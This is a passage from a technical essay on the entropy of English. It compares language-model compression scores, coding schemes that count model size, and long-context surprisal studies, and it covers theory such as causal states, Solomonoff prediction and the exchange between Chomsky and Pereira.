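| Qwen3-14B, 2026 | 2026 news | Bytes | 0.60 | No |

The 0.13-bit difference between LLaMA-7B's two scores may come partly from memorised Wikipedia articles and partly from the subject and style of a 1924 collection of folklore. The scores don't show how much each contributes.

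Genre alone can change a score by more than years of progress in language models. Qwen3-14B needed over three times as many bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake* as for the encyclical, even though the novel has been in print since 1939 and could have been in the model's training data. Scores can also differ within a genre. On the leaderboard, the base version of Qwen3-14B needs 0.68 bits per byte for BBC news and 0.60 for Greene's news articles. That gap is about as large as the one between Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-31B on the BBC articles.

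Removing capitals and punctuation makes a text easier to predict for a program that learns from it directly. Teahan and Cleary found that converting ordinary text to 27 symbols improved PPM's compression by about 10 per cent. The effect may be the opposite for a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that LLaMA had learned from normally printed text, so testing it on lower-case letters without punctuation may put it at a disadvantage.

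A large vocabulary gives an untrained model a head start, but the division into tokens also affects the results of trained models. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on the same text with different vocabularies. Compared with single characters, a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens made the compressed file about a sixth smaller for a network with 200,000 parameters, but about 40 per cent larger for one with 38 million. In theory, the choice of vocabulary should make no difference, because dividing the text into tokens loses no information.

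A model can also produce the same string from different sequences of tokens. Brown and colleagues gave the example of "bedrock", which can be one token or two. The string's true probability under the model is the sum over all such sequences, but testers normally score only one. The resulting estimate is slightly too high but is still a valid upper bound on the entropy.

Chance affects these scores much less than it did in the experiments with people, such as Cover and King's, whose main result came from 75 characters. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found that scores fluctuated on short test texts and stabilized once the text exceeded about 100,000 characters. In the LLaMA-7B test, ten batches of about 457,000 characters each gave scores from 0.67 to 0.75 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

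### Charging for the model

None of the language model scores above includes the model itself, but a receiver without it cannot decode the file. A two-part code counts both parts:

total length = bits for the text, given the model + bits for the model and its program

This rule prevents cheating by memorisation. Someone could store the whole test text in the decoding program and send an empty file, but a two-part code would still count the text as part of the program's size.

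The rule reverses the ranking in Greene's test because the smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter, while the news sample is only one megabyte.

| Compressor | Text only (bits per byte) | Text and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 112,001 |

The model's size is fixed, so it matters less as the text gets longer. Qwen3-0.6B uses 1.67 fewer bits (0.21 bytes) than zstd to encode each byte of text. These savings add up to the model's own 600 megabytes after about 2.88 gigabytes of news, if the rest of the news is as predictable as Greene's sample. By the same calculation, Qwen3-14B gives a smaller total than zstd after about 60 gigabytes, and a smaller total than Qwen3-0.6B only after about 530 gigabytes. The best model for a two-part code therefore depends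 on how much text there is to compress.

Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of text with the network's nearly useless initial predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that piece in exactly the same way, so the networks remain identical, and they continue with the next piece. The total length is

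Σ −log₂ pₜ₋₁(xₜ | earlier text) + bits for the program

where pₜ₋₁ is the prediction of the network after training on everything before piece t. The poor early predictions are the price of learning. PPM works this way when it starts with empty counts. Its 2.40 bits on the Jefferson chapter include the cost of learning English from that chapter, while the 1.60 bits after training leave out what it had learned from Malone's other writing.

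Two competitions use the same billion bytes of Wikipedia as Delétang and colleagues. They show how low the score can go when the decompressor's size is counted. The Hutter Prize (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*) limits memory and running time. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won it in September 2024 with a total of 110.8 million bytes, or 0.886 bits per byte. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* has looser limits. Its listed leader, nncp, trains a neural network as it compresses and has a total of 107.3 million bytes, or 0.858 bits per byte. The decompressor accounts for only 0.6 million of those bytes.

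Chinchilla 70B needed 0.66 bits per byte on this file when Delétang and colleagues did not count its parameters in the compressed size. Counting them at two bytes each made the result 140 times as large as the original file. The 0.2-bit difference between Chinchilla's score without parameters and nncp's total is a rough estimate of how much a model can gain from training on outside data, which in this case probably included the test file.

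An estimate of the entropy of English can legitimately leave out the model's size if the test text is new. Entropy describes a source that could produce text forever, and over enough text a fixed model size adds almost nothing per byte. Estimates from human guessers also leave out what the guessers had already learned. Teahan and Cleary calculated from research on language learning that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 and 550 million words. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that compression contests should also switch to future text, such as later edits to Wikipedia, because counting model size rules out large models almost automatically. In its example, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress 800 terabytes of text before the savings matched its extra size. Counting the model's size remains useful when the test text is old, or when the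 question is how efficiently a program learns from scratch.

### The entropy of the text that models write

No experiment has yet separated a model's score into the entropy of the text and the penalty for wrong probabilities. As Ren and colleagues point out, each new record shows that models have improved. We don't know how much further they can improve, so English may be far more predictable than 0.6 bits per byte suggests.

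One might also try to estimate the entropy of English from text that a model writes. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, its output would have the same statistics as human text, and the entropy rate of that output would equal the model's cross-entropy on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) notes that the two should nearly match in an accurate model.

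A model can be inaccurate even if the entropy of its output matches its cross-entropy on English. A program that gives all 27 symbols equal probability has a cross-entropy of 4.75 bits per symbol on English, and its output also has an entropy of 4.75 bits per symbol. A program that writes only the letter A has an output entropy of zero but an infinite cross-entropy on English. So the entropy of a model's output is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of English.

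Scharringhausen compared text written by language models with text produced by people. Eighteen models wrote essays on about a thousand subjects. The estimated entropy of their combined output was between 0.57 and 0.62 bits, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. Scharringhausen reports these figures per word, although the contexts consist of characters. The figures also come from the unreliable extrapolation described in the first section, so only the direction of the difference deserves any weight. Small samples bias the estimates downward, and the models' text was by far the largest sample, so the bias would tend to lower the human figures more and hide the difference.

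The choice of text offers a simpler explanation. Every essay answered nearly the same request, while the human corpus covers many genres. A thousand human essays on the same subjects might also be unusually predictable. Scharringhausen also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lower temperatures should reduce the entropy of the output, but the estimates hardly changed between 0.3 and 1.0. Contexts of six characters may be too short to detect the effect, which is another reason for caution.

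How well model-written text compresses also depends on the predictor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that arithmetic coding of such text was twice as effective when the predicting models had small sets of extra parameters trained for a particular subject area.

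## How uncertainty falls as the context grows

Shannon's subject did clearly better with 100 known letters than with 14, but Shannon tested no lengths in between and none beyond 100. His results therefore don't show whether uncertainty about the next letter levels off near 100 letters or keeps falling. The entropy rate is the level at which uncertainty settles, so if it falls towards zero, "one bit per letter" describes English only at one length of context.

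### Early answers from human guessers

In *Long-Range Constraints in the Statistical Structure of Printed English*, Burton and Licklider (1955) repeated Shannon's experiment with ten novels of similar difficulty instead of one biography. At each of ten context lengths, they used ten passages from every novel. Their guessers improved as the context grew to about 32 letters, and hardly at all after that. This suggests that uncertainty stops falling early, but 100 passages per length are too few to reveal a slow decline. With the same number of passages, Shannon's upper bound had a standard error of about 0.2 bits, while the uncertainty of the language models discussed below falls on books by an average of only about 0.03 bits per character each time the context doubles.

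In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg used Shannon's own figures to propose that uncertainty falls like 1/√N, where N is the context length, toward zero rather than levelling off. According to Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, Hilberg replotted the figures with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, and saw that about a dozen points lay roughly on one.

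Shannon's table supports a 1/√N decay only loosely. Such a decay would divide the uncertainty by ten from the first letter to the 101st, from 4.03 bits to 0.40, which is below Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. From the 15th letter to the 101st, it would divide the uncertainty by 2.6, while Shannon's upper bound falls by a factor of 1.6 and his lower bound by a factor of 2. The true values could lie anywhere between the bounds, so the uncertainty could fall by a factor of 2.6, but it could also level off at one bit.

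### What an entropy rate of zero would mean

A text with an entropy rate of zero still carries information, but the amount grows more slowly than the text. Under Hilberg's law, the information in n letters is proportional to √n. Suppose the first 100 letters carry 100 bits, so the total is 10√n bits. Then 10,000 letters carry 1,000 bits, and a million letters, the length of a long novel, carry 10,000 bits. An ideal compressor could store that novel in 1,250 bytes, less than a page of plain text. The uncertainty about the next letter is the rate at which the total grows, 5/√n bits per letter, which is 0.5 bits after 100 letters, 0.05 after 10,000 and 0.005 after a million.

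The entire past of a source with zero entropy rate would determine its next letter. Dębowski calls this unrealistic for language, though he adds that "we may be wrong". It is mathematically possible, since *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) gives an example of random processes with zero entropy rate.

A weaker version of the conjecture allows a floor. It says that the information in n letters is

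H(n) = hn + Anᵝ

where h is the entropy rate, A is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Hilberg's own version has h = 0 and β = 1/2. The information that two neighbouring blocks of n letters share is 2H(n) − H(2n). The terms with h cancel, which leaves (2 − 2ᵝ)Anᵝ. Researchers can therefore test whether distant text matters without knowing the floor.

Dębowski proved that shared information grows in this way if a text of n letters describes about nᵝ independent facts and keeps returning to them. For example, a novel might mention a character's limp in chapter one and again in chapter nine. He also proved that such a text must contain at least about nᵝ/log n different words. Vocabulary does grow roughly as a power of text length, but this is only weak evidence that texts describe facts in this way, because he did not prove that such vocabulary growth requires it. Randomly typed letters and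 spaces also produce "words" that follow a version of Zipf's law.

Compressors can give misleading results in such tests. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that estimates of shared information from the Lempel–Ziv method, on which gzip is based, grow roughly as a power law both for language and for simple artificial sources whose shared information grows only logarithmically. Estimates from a different code distinguished language from these sources.

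### Extrapolating from a compressor

Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, tested Hilberg's claim on a large scale. They collected 20 bodies of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes. They compressed the first 64 characters of each with a PPM program, then the first 128, and so on up to the full text. Bits per character fell as the text grew, and they fitted curves to estimate the limit it was approaching.

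One curve was a power law plus a constant, the same form that Ren and colleagues fitted to human guesses. The other was the exponential of such a curve, which approaches its limit more slowly. The second fitted better, with an average error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0113 for the first. For English, the first gave a limit of 1.30 bits per character and the second 1.13. Takahira and colleagues concluded that the entropy rate is positive, although they could not completely exclude zero. If the rate were zero, the logarithm of the compression rate would have to fall towards minus infinity, but on their plots it bent slightly upwards for the largest texts.

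This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of distant context. The program starts with empty counts, so its score improves mainly because it has processed more English. It also never uses more than the previous 32 characters. When the team shuffled the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, the results for large samples hardly changed, as expected, since the program cannot use sentence order. The limit of 1.13 bits is therefore an estimate for this kind of program, and language models have since scored well below it.

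### Ten thousand characters of context

Scheibner and colleagues separated the effect of context from that of learning by using models that had already been trained. They tested OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had trained themselves on far less data. They drew 30,000 long passages from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and averaged each model's surprisal at every position up to the 4,096th token, about 20,000 characters in. Their own model could handle only half that length.

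At 100 characters of context, the models' scores lie within Shannon's bounds. They keep falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters but differ more below 100, where spelling and grammar matter most. The fourth, trained on less data, does somewhat worse, but its curve has a similar shape.

OLMo needs considerably more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia, and its score for poems seems to reach a real plateau as the context grows. Some passages may span several short poems, which would limit how much the earlier lines help predict the later ones.

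Average uncertainty falls as the context grows because of two changes that contribute about equally. A larger share of tokens becomes almost certain, forming a separate peak near zero in the distribution of uncertainty. The uncertainty of the other tokens also gradually falls.

The team also scored their own model during training. It soon came close to its final score with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones, so it learned to use distant text last.

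### Correlations between distant letters

If distant text helps prediction, some trace of it should appear in simple counts. Scheibner and colleagues looked for one without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs d places apart and calculated the mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one character reveals about the other:

I(d) = Σ Q(c, c′) log₂ [Q(c, c′) / (Q(c) Q(c′))]

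Here Q(c, c′) is the share of pairs made up of c and c′, and Q(c) is the overall share of c. If the characters are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is I(d). With 93 characters there are only 8,649 possible pairs, so about a billion samples were enough for the team to detect information well below 0.0001 bits.

Most of the correlation between characters disappears within a distance of 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder extends for thousands. In web text, this remainder falls roughly as d^−0.12, where d is the distance, so characters ten times as far apart share about three quarters as much information. The correlation is weaker in Wikipedia. Beyond 1,000 characters, it also seems to drop faster there than in web text, and OLMo's score falls more slowly.

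Such correlations can arise without one distant letter directly influencing another. A page full of prices, for example, has many digits at both ends because of its subject. Scheibner and colleagues point out that uncertainty could fall for a similar reason, if each page has a hidden property, such as its topic, that a model identifies more precisely as the context grows. They add that for this explanation to hold, the remaining words would have to carry less than half a bit per character once the model had identified the property.

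The researchers are also unsure whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. Memorisation could account for part of the fall in uncertainty, because a longer extract is easier to match to a page from training. They included dated BBC articles to test models on text too new to be in the training data.

### A hundred thousand characters

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements about tenfold. They used 500 digitised books, 500 long scientific documents and four base models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. At several positions in each document, they gave a model some of the preceding bytes and scored the next 32 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the context and scored the same tokens again. Reusing the same tokens matters because uncertainty varies far more from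 passage to passage than with context.

Every doubling of the context improved prediction, up to about 100 kilobytes, or several chapters of a book. The gain from each doubling shrank as a power of the context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. With an exponent of 0.3, each doubling brings 81 per cent of the gain of the one before. Larger models predicted better, but their curves had the same shape. The same models gave different curves for computer code and formal proofs, so the pattern in prose does not come from the models alone.

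Lufkin and colleagues also shuffled the earlier text in chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens, leaving the chunk nearest the scored passage in place. The shuffled text helped less, and it helped least when the chunks were smallest. This counts against the idea that distant text helps only by revealing the topic, since shuffling keeps nearly all the same words. The evidence is inconclusive because the models had learned from text in its normal order and may handle scrambled text badly.

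The shape of the curve seems to count against Hilberg, even though uncertainty falls steadily and has not yet visibly levelled off. Gains that shrink by a fixed proportion have a finite sum, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. On books, the models' uncertainty fell by about 1.35 bits per token between 16 tokens of context and 100 kilobytes. If the gains keep shrinking with an exponent of 0.3, all further doublings of the context would remove only about 0.17 bits per token, or 0.04 bits per byte. The uncertainty of such models on ordinary prose is still roughly half a bit per byte or more, so it would level off well above zero.

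De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, reached a similar result by refitting Scheibner and colleagues' curves. In De Giuli's theory, each document follows its own variant of a grammar, and a reader learns about that variant whenever a new rule appears. New rules appear ever more rarely, so each further stretch of text teaches less. The fitted floors are 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. For web text, De Giuli's figures in nats per token convert to between 0.71 bits for Llama and 0.84 for the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained. (Three of the conversions appear in the wrong rows of De Giuli's table.)

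A floor set by the text alone would be the same for every model, so the 0.13-bit difference must come from the models or the fitting. For Llama and Qwen, the fit is also poor at the longest contexts, where it matters most. Their measured scores are still falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curves are almost flat.

### Could a text's structure explain the one-bit figure?

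None of these curves explains why English carries about one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) relates the figure to how a text divides into parts. A story divides into a few main episodes, each episode into smaller ones, and so on down to single words. These divisions form a tree, with the whole story at the top and individual tokens at the bottom.

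They model the tree as a random process. A text of N tokens splits into at most K parts, with every way of placing the K − 1 dividing lines equally likely. Parts can be empty, and a piece stops splitting if all the lines fall at its ends. The number of possible splits is

Z_K(N) = (N + K − 1)! / [N! (K − 1)!]

The entropy of the whole tree is the entropy of the first split plus the average entropy of the trees inside the parts:

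H(N) = ln Z_K(N) + K Σ [Z_{K−1}(N − n) / Z_K(N)] H(n)

The sum runs over part sizes n from 2 to N − 1, and the fraction is the probability that a given part has n tokens.

With K = 2, three tokens can first split in four ways: 3+0, 2+1, 1+2 and 0+3. The 3+0 and 0+3 splits end the process. The other two leave a pair of tokens, which can split as 2+0, 1+1 or 0+2. The first split has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The second has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but happens only half of the time, so it adds 0.55 nats on average. The total is 1.39 + 0.55 = 1.94 nats.

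For long texts, the entropy grows in proportion to length, at about 2.5 nats per token when K = 4. The language model Llama-3.3-70B had an average surprisal of 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories. At four characters per token, both figures are about 0.9 bits per character.

Zhong and colleagues had language models repeatedly divide stories into coherent parts. They chose K by comparing the sizes of these parts with those from random splitting, not by matching the surprisal. They did this for four kinds of text, using two models to make the divisions. In the table, a lower mismatch means a better fit, and the last column shows the mismatch when the splits really are random.

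| Texts | Best K | Mismatch at best K | Mismatch for random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories by AI | 2 | 0.144 and 0.178 | 0.133 |
| Children's stories by people | 3 | 0.128 and 0.183 | 0.181 |
| Reddit fiction | 4 | 0.054 and 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Modern poetry | 6 | 0.149 and 0.135 | 0.152 |

The surprisal rises in the same order as K and is close to the formula's predicted entropy in each case, which is better evidence than a single match. But K must be a whole number, and the predicted entropy changes a lot with K, from about 1.1 nats for K = 2 to 2.5 for K = 4. For the AI-written children's stories, one of the two models gave mismatches of 0.144 for K = 2 and 0.164 for K = 4, so a small difference in fit determines which of two very different predictions is used.

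A more basic problem is that the tree records where a text divides, while surprisal measures which words it contains. If a fixed procedure derives the tree from the text, then

entropy of text = entropy of tree + entropy of text once the tree is known

The trees of real stories must have a lower entropy than the random trees, even though their parts have similar sizes. If the tree accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats per token, only 0.06 nats would remain for the choice of words. That is too little, because a writer could change every name, place and event in a story and keep the same divisions. The language models' divisions did follow clause boundaries much more often than random splits do.

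Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world, and that the results may be sensitive to how the smallest parts split. The theory also doesn't produce the slow decline described above. For K = 4, its total entropy grows almost linearly after about five tokens, so more context no longer improves prediction.

### Telling a small floor from none

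*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) still describes whether the entropy rate of language is above zero as an open question. Better scores alone cannot settle it, because however low they go, the true rate could be zero or slightly more. A score can rule out a proposed minimum that is higher than the score, as happened to the 1.13-bit estimate.

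The shape of the curve is more informative. If uncertainty follows a power law down to zero, each doubling of context removes the same share of what remains. That share is 29 per cent under Hilberg's 1/√N law and 19 per cent with an exponent of 0.3. If uncertainty instead levels off at a floor above zero, the share shrinks towards zero. On the rough calculation above for books, doubling the context at 100 kilobytes removes about 0.03 bits per token from a remaining uncertainty of roughly two bits or more, which is less than 2 per cent. This points clearly to a floor for today's models, but part of it may be the models' own error. The test would need repeating as models improve, to see whether the share removed at a given length rises.

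Another approach is to look for details that no amount of earlier text could reveal. Suppose every 2,000 characters of a text contained one new seven-digit number chosen at random. Each number would carry 23 bits, so the entropy rate would be at least 0.012 bits per character. Names, dates, typing errors and choices between synonyms may have a similar effect. The rate could be zero only if such details became ever rarer or ever more predictable as the text went on. A floor of 0.012 bits per character would be far too small to see in any curve measured so far.

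## What a good predictor must have learned, in theory

Bits per character measure how well a person or program predicts, but not what the predictor knows. Artificial sources help connect performance to knowledge, because their rules are simple enough for us to work out both the exact entropy rate and what a predictor must know to reach it.

### The even process

The even process produces a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come only in runs of even length. Each flip of a fair coin adds 0 to the sequence for heads or 11 for tails. One possible stretch is 0110011110.

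On average, two flips produce one 0 and one pair of 1s, which makes three symbols. A third of the symbols are therefore 0s, and a code that handles each symbol independently needs 0.918 bits per symbol. But those three symbols come from only two coin flips of one bit each, so the entropy rate is 2/3, or 0.667 bits per symbol. Crutchfield and Feldman give both figures in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*.

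To reach 0.667 bits, a predictor must track whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. The next symbol is certain to be a 1 after an odd number of 1s, but 0 and 1 are equally likely after an even number or straight after a 0. This takes one bit of memory, which flips with every 1 and resets at every 0.

A predictor that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols cannot always determine whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length. If those symbols include a 0, it can count the 1s after the most recent 0, but if they are all 1s, the run started before them and its full length is unknown.

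| Recent symbols visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score (bits per symbol) | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.730 | 0.675 | 0.6669 |

Adding two symbols to the window halves the excess over 0.667, but no window of fixed length removes it. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) likewise finds that the excess disappears only in the limit of an infinitely long window. A predictor with one bit of the right kind of memory therefore does better than one with a fixed window of any length.

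### Causal states

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states, which extend this idea to other sources. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. In the even process, the pasts 00 and 011 belong to the same state because a coin flip decides the next symbol after either one. The past 01 belongs to the other state.

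Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, proved three results about causal states. No summary of the past predicts better than the causal state. Any summary that predicts equally well must distinguish pasts from different causal states, except for pasts with probability zero. The causal states also need less memory than any other summary that predicts as well.

A perfect predictor must keep these pasts apart. If it treated two causal states as one, it would predict from a mixture of their futures, and mixing different distributions raises the entropy, as in the proof of Shannon's lower bound. In the even process, the next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit in one state and 0 bits in the other, for an average of 0.667 bits when weighted by how often each state occurs. A predictor that merges the two states gives a 1 a probability of 2/3, for an entropy of 0.918 bits. Ignoring parity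 therefore adds 0.25 bits of uncertainty per symbol.

The theorems concern futures of all lengths, so they show which pasts a perfect predictor must eventually treat differently, but not what it must hold in memory at each moment. Consider a source that writes two coin flips and then a third symbol, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The first flip doesn't help predict the second, but the third symbol depends on both. A recurrent network must store the first flip in its running summary at once, while a language model that can look back over the whole text may not use it until it predicts the third symbol.

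### Belief states

In the even process, an observer who has seen a 0 knows the state of the source from then on. For other sources, the observer can only know how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

Crutchfield and Feldman describe a source with three hidden states, A, B and C, in which an observer sees only 0s and 1s:

- From A, it writes 0 and moves to A or B with equal probability.
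- From B, it either writes 0 and stays in B or writes 1 and moves to C, with equal probability.
- From C, it writes 0 and moves to A or B with equal probability.

A 1 tells the observer that the source is now in C. After the next 0, A and B are equally likely. If another 0 follows, B becomes more likely. The source writes a 0 for certain from A but only half of the time from B, so the total probability of a 0 is 3/4. In a third of those cases the source ends up in A, and in two thirds it ends up in B. Repeating the calculation gives:

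| 0s since the last 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the source is in B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |

The probabilities keep changing as the 0s continue, so a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states for a source that has only three. During a run of 0s, the predictor can't determine whether the source is in A or B, but it only needs to count the 0s since the last 1.

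A perfect predictor's states may therefore look nothing like the states of the source, and *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* warns against confusing the two. A belief state is always enough to predict as well as possible, because it determines the probability of every future. In this example, each belief leads to a different prediction, so the belief states and the causal states are the same. In other sources, two beliefs may lead to identical predictions, and a predictor can then treat them as one. Researchers have since looked for belief states inside trained networks, and a later section examines those networks' internal activity.

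### Predictive information

The entropy rate does not show how much there was to learn from the past of a sequence. Three sources that Crutchfield and Feldman analyse have the same entropy rate but differ greatly in structure:

| Source | Bits per symbol, coded independently | Entropy rate | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean process: a 1 always follows a 0, and otherwise a coin decides | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
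| Even process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.92 |
| Two coin flips, then a symbol showing whether they differ | 1 | 0.667 | About 2 |

The last column gives the predictive information, the number of bits that the past of a sequence carries about its future. Adding up the excess over the entropy rate at every window length gives this number. For the even process, the sum begins 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.13 + 0.10 and approaches 0.918. Crutchfield and Feldman's estimate is slightly lower, at 0.902, probably because they added up a limited number of terms. A fair coin has the highest possible entropy rate for two symbols but no predictive information, because its past flips carry no information about later ones.

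Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, used predictive information to measure how much there is to learn in a sequence. Suppose, for example, someone picks a coin's probability of heads at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then flips it many times. An observer who knew the bias would need 0.72 bits per flip on average. An observer who doesn't know it needs a full bit for the first flip and, on average, less for later ones. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

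Over n flips, not knowing the bias adds about ½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits to the predictor's total loss. The addition is 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. This extra loss equals the information the flips have revealed about the bias. Only the bias connects earlier flips with later ones, so the extra loss also equals the predictive information of the first n flips. It grows without limit, because more flips determine the bias to more decimal places, but it grows slowly.

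If a source has K unknown parameters instead of one, the predictive information typically grows as (K/2) log₂ n. If no fixed number of parameters describes it, the growth can follow a power of n, which is much faster. Crutchfield and Feldman review studies of the Bible, Grimms' fairy tales and *Moby-Dick* in which the uncertainty approached its limit as a power of the context length, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.6. Single books are too short to establish whether this pattern continues, but if it did, the predictive information of English would also grow as a power of text length, which is the weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture.

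Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that a perfect predictor must remember at least as many bits as the past carries about the future, which is the predictive information. It can need to remember far more. In the three-state source above, the predictive information is only 0.147 bits, but a perfect predictor must know the number of 0s since the last 1, which has an entropy of 2.71 bits. That is about eighteen times the predictive information, and no shorter summary of the past preserves all of it.

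### Solomonoff's bound and its price

All these examples assume that the predictor knows the rules of the source, or at least their general form. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of induction in the 1960s and 1970s, showed how to predict with almost no such knowledge. His predictor considers every source whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and gives more weight to sources with short descriptions. A simple form of the rule is

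M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x)

where ν runs over the possible sources, ν(x) is the probability that a source gives to the text x, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source.

The true source, μ, is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) times μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The predictor therefore needs at most K(μ) bits more than someone who already knows the source, however long the text is. If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the predictor needs at most 1,000 extra bits in total, or 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

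A similar bound applies to errors in the predicted probabilities. If the sequence follows a fixed rule with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives

Σ (1 − M(xₜ | earlier symbols)) ≤ K ln 2

where K is the length of the shortest program that writes the sequence. With a 1,000-bit program, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong symbols add up to at most 693 over the whole infinite sequence. For random sources of 0s and 1s, the expected total of the squared errors is at most half of K(μ) ln 2. As *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out, a limit on the expected total guarantees small later errors only for most sequences.

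No computer can run this predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that none of its infinitely many versions is computable, though a program can calculate better and better approximations. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that any other predictor with the same guarantee must also be uncomputable.

For every computable predictor, there is a sequence that it predicts badly. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and always writing the symbol the predictor rates less likely to come next. The program is hardly longer than the predictor, so the sequence has a short description. Yet the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half, so it needs at least one bit for every symbol. Any real learner, whether a child or a language model, can predict only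 some kinds of sequence well. Solomonoff's bound therefore shows that learning from data alone is possible in principle, but not that any particular learner will learn English this way.

### Why a near-perfect score proves less

The theorem about causal states applies only to a predictor that reaches the entropy rate exactly. A predictor of the even process that sees only the last ten symbols scores 0.675 bits, 1.2 per cent above the entropy rate. It falls short of the best possible prediction only when all ten are 1s, which happens at one position in 32. After a 0 and eleven 1s, it gives another 0 a probability of 1/3, although the source can never produce a 0 there.

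Another predictor might track parity correctly but always assign a 1.6 per cent chance to a 0 where only a 1 is possible. It would also score 0.675, even though it has learned the rule and the other predictor has never represented it. A test on long runs of 1s would distinguish them.

A rule that is rarely needed has little effect on an average score, even if it is important. Suppose that once in every 10,000 characters, the next word depends on following an argument. A predictor that cannot follow the argument gives the right word a probability of 1/8, while a better one is almost certain of it. The difference is about 3 bits at that point, or 0.0003 bits per character overall. The scores of LLaMA-7B on different batches of Wikipedia varied by far more than this. Over a trillion characters, however, the difference adds up to about 300 million bits, so training can reward the skill even if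 it hardly changes a test score.

A perfect score doesn't determine how a predictor works. A program could predict the even process by storing one bit for parity, or by counting all the 1s since the last 0 and checking whether the total is even. Both make the same predictions, but the counter has infinitely many states. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem allows this because a perfect predictor may distinguish pasts that lead to the same predictions. They also note that the theorem places no restriction on pasts that never occur. After the string 010, which the even process cannot produce, two perfect predictors may disagree completely. This matters when people use a trained model on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

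### Chomsky's argument and Pereira's reply

Long before language models, linguists disagreed about whether prediction could reveal anything important about grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two sentences:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. They read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat both as equally remote from English, so grammar could not be a matter of statistics.

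Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Simple counting does work that way, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already developed a method for reserving some probability for unseen events, which Good published in 1953. Pereira's own model sorts words into 16 hidden classes and predicts each word from the class of the word before it:

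p(next word | word) = Σ p(next word | class) p(class | word)

The model learns the classes from the text, without any labels for nouns or verbs. If "green" tends to belong to a class that comes before words like "ideas", the model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability without having seen that phrase. After training on newspaper text, it gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. In Shannon's terms, the reversed sentence carries almost 18 bits more information.

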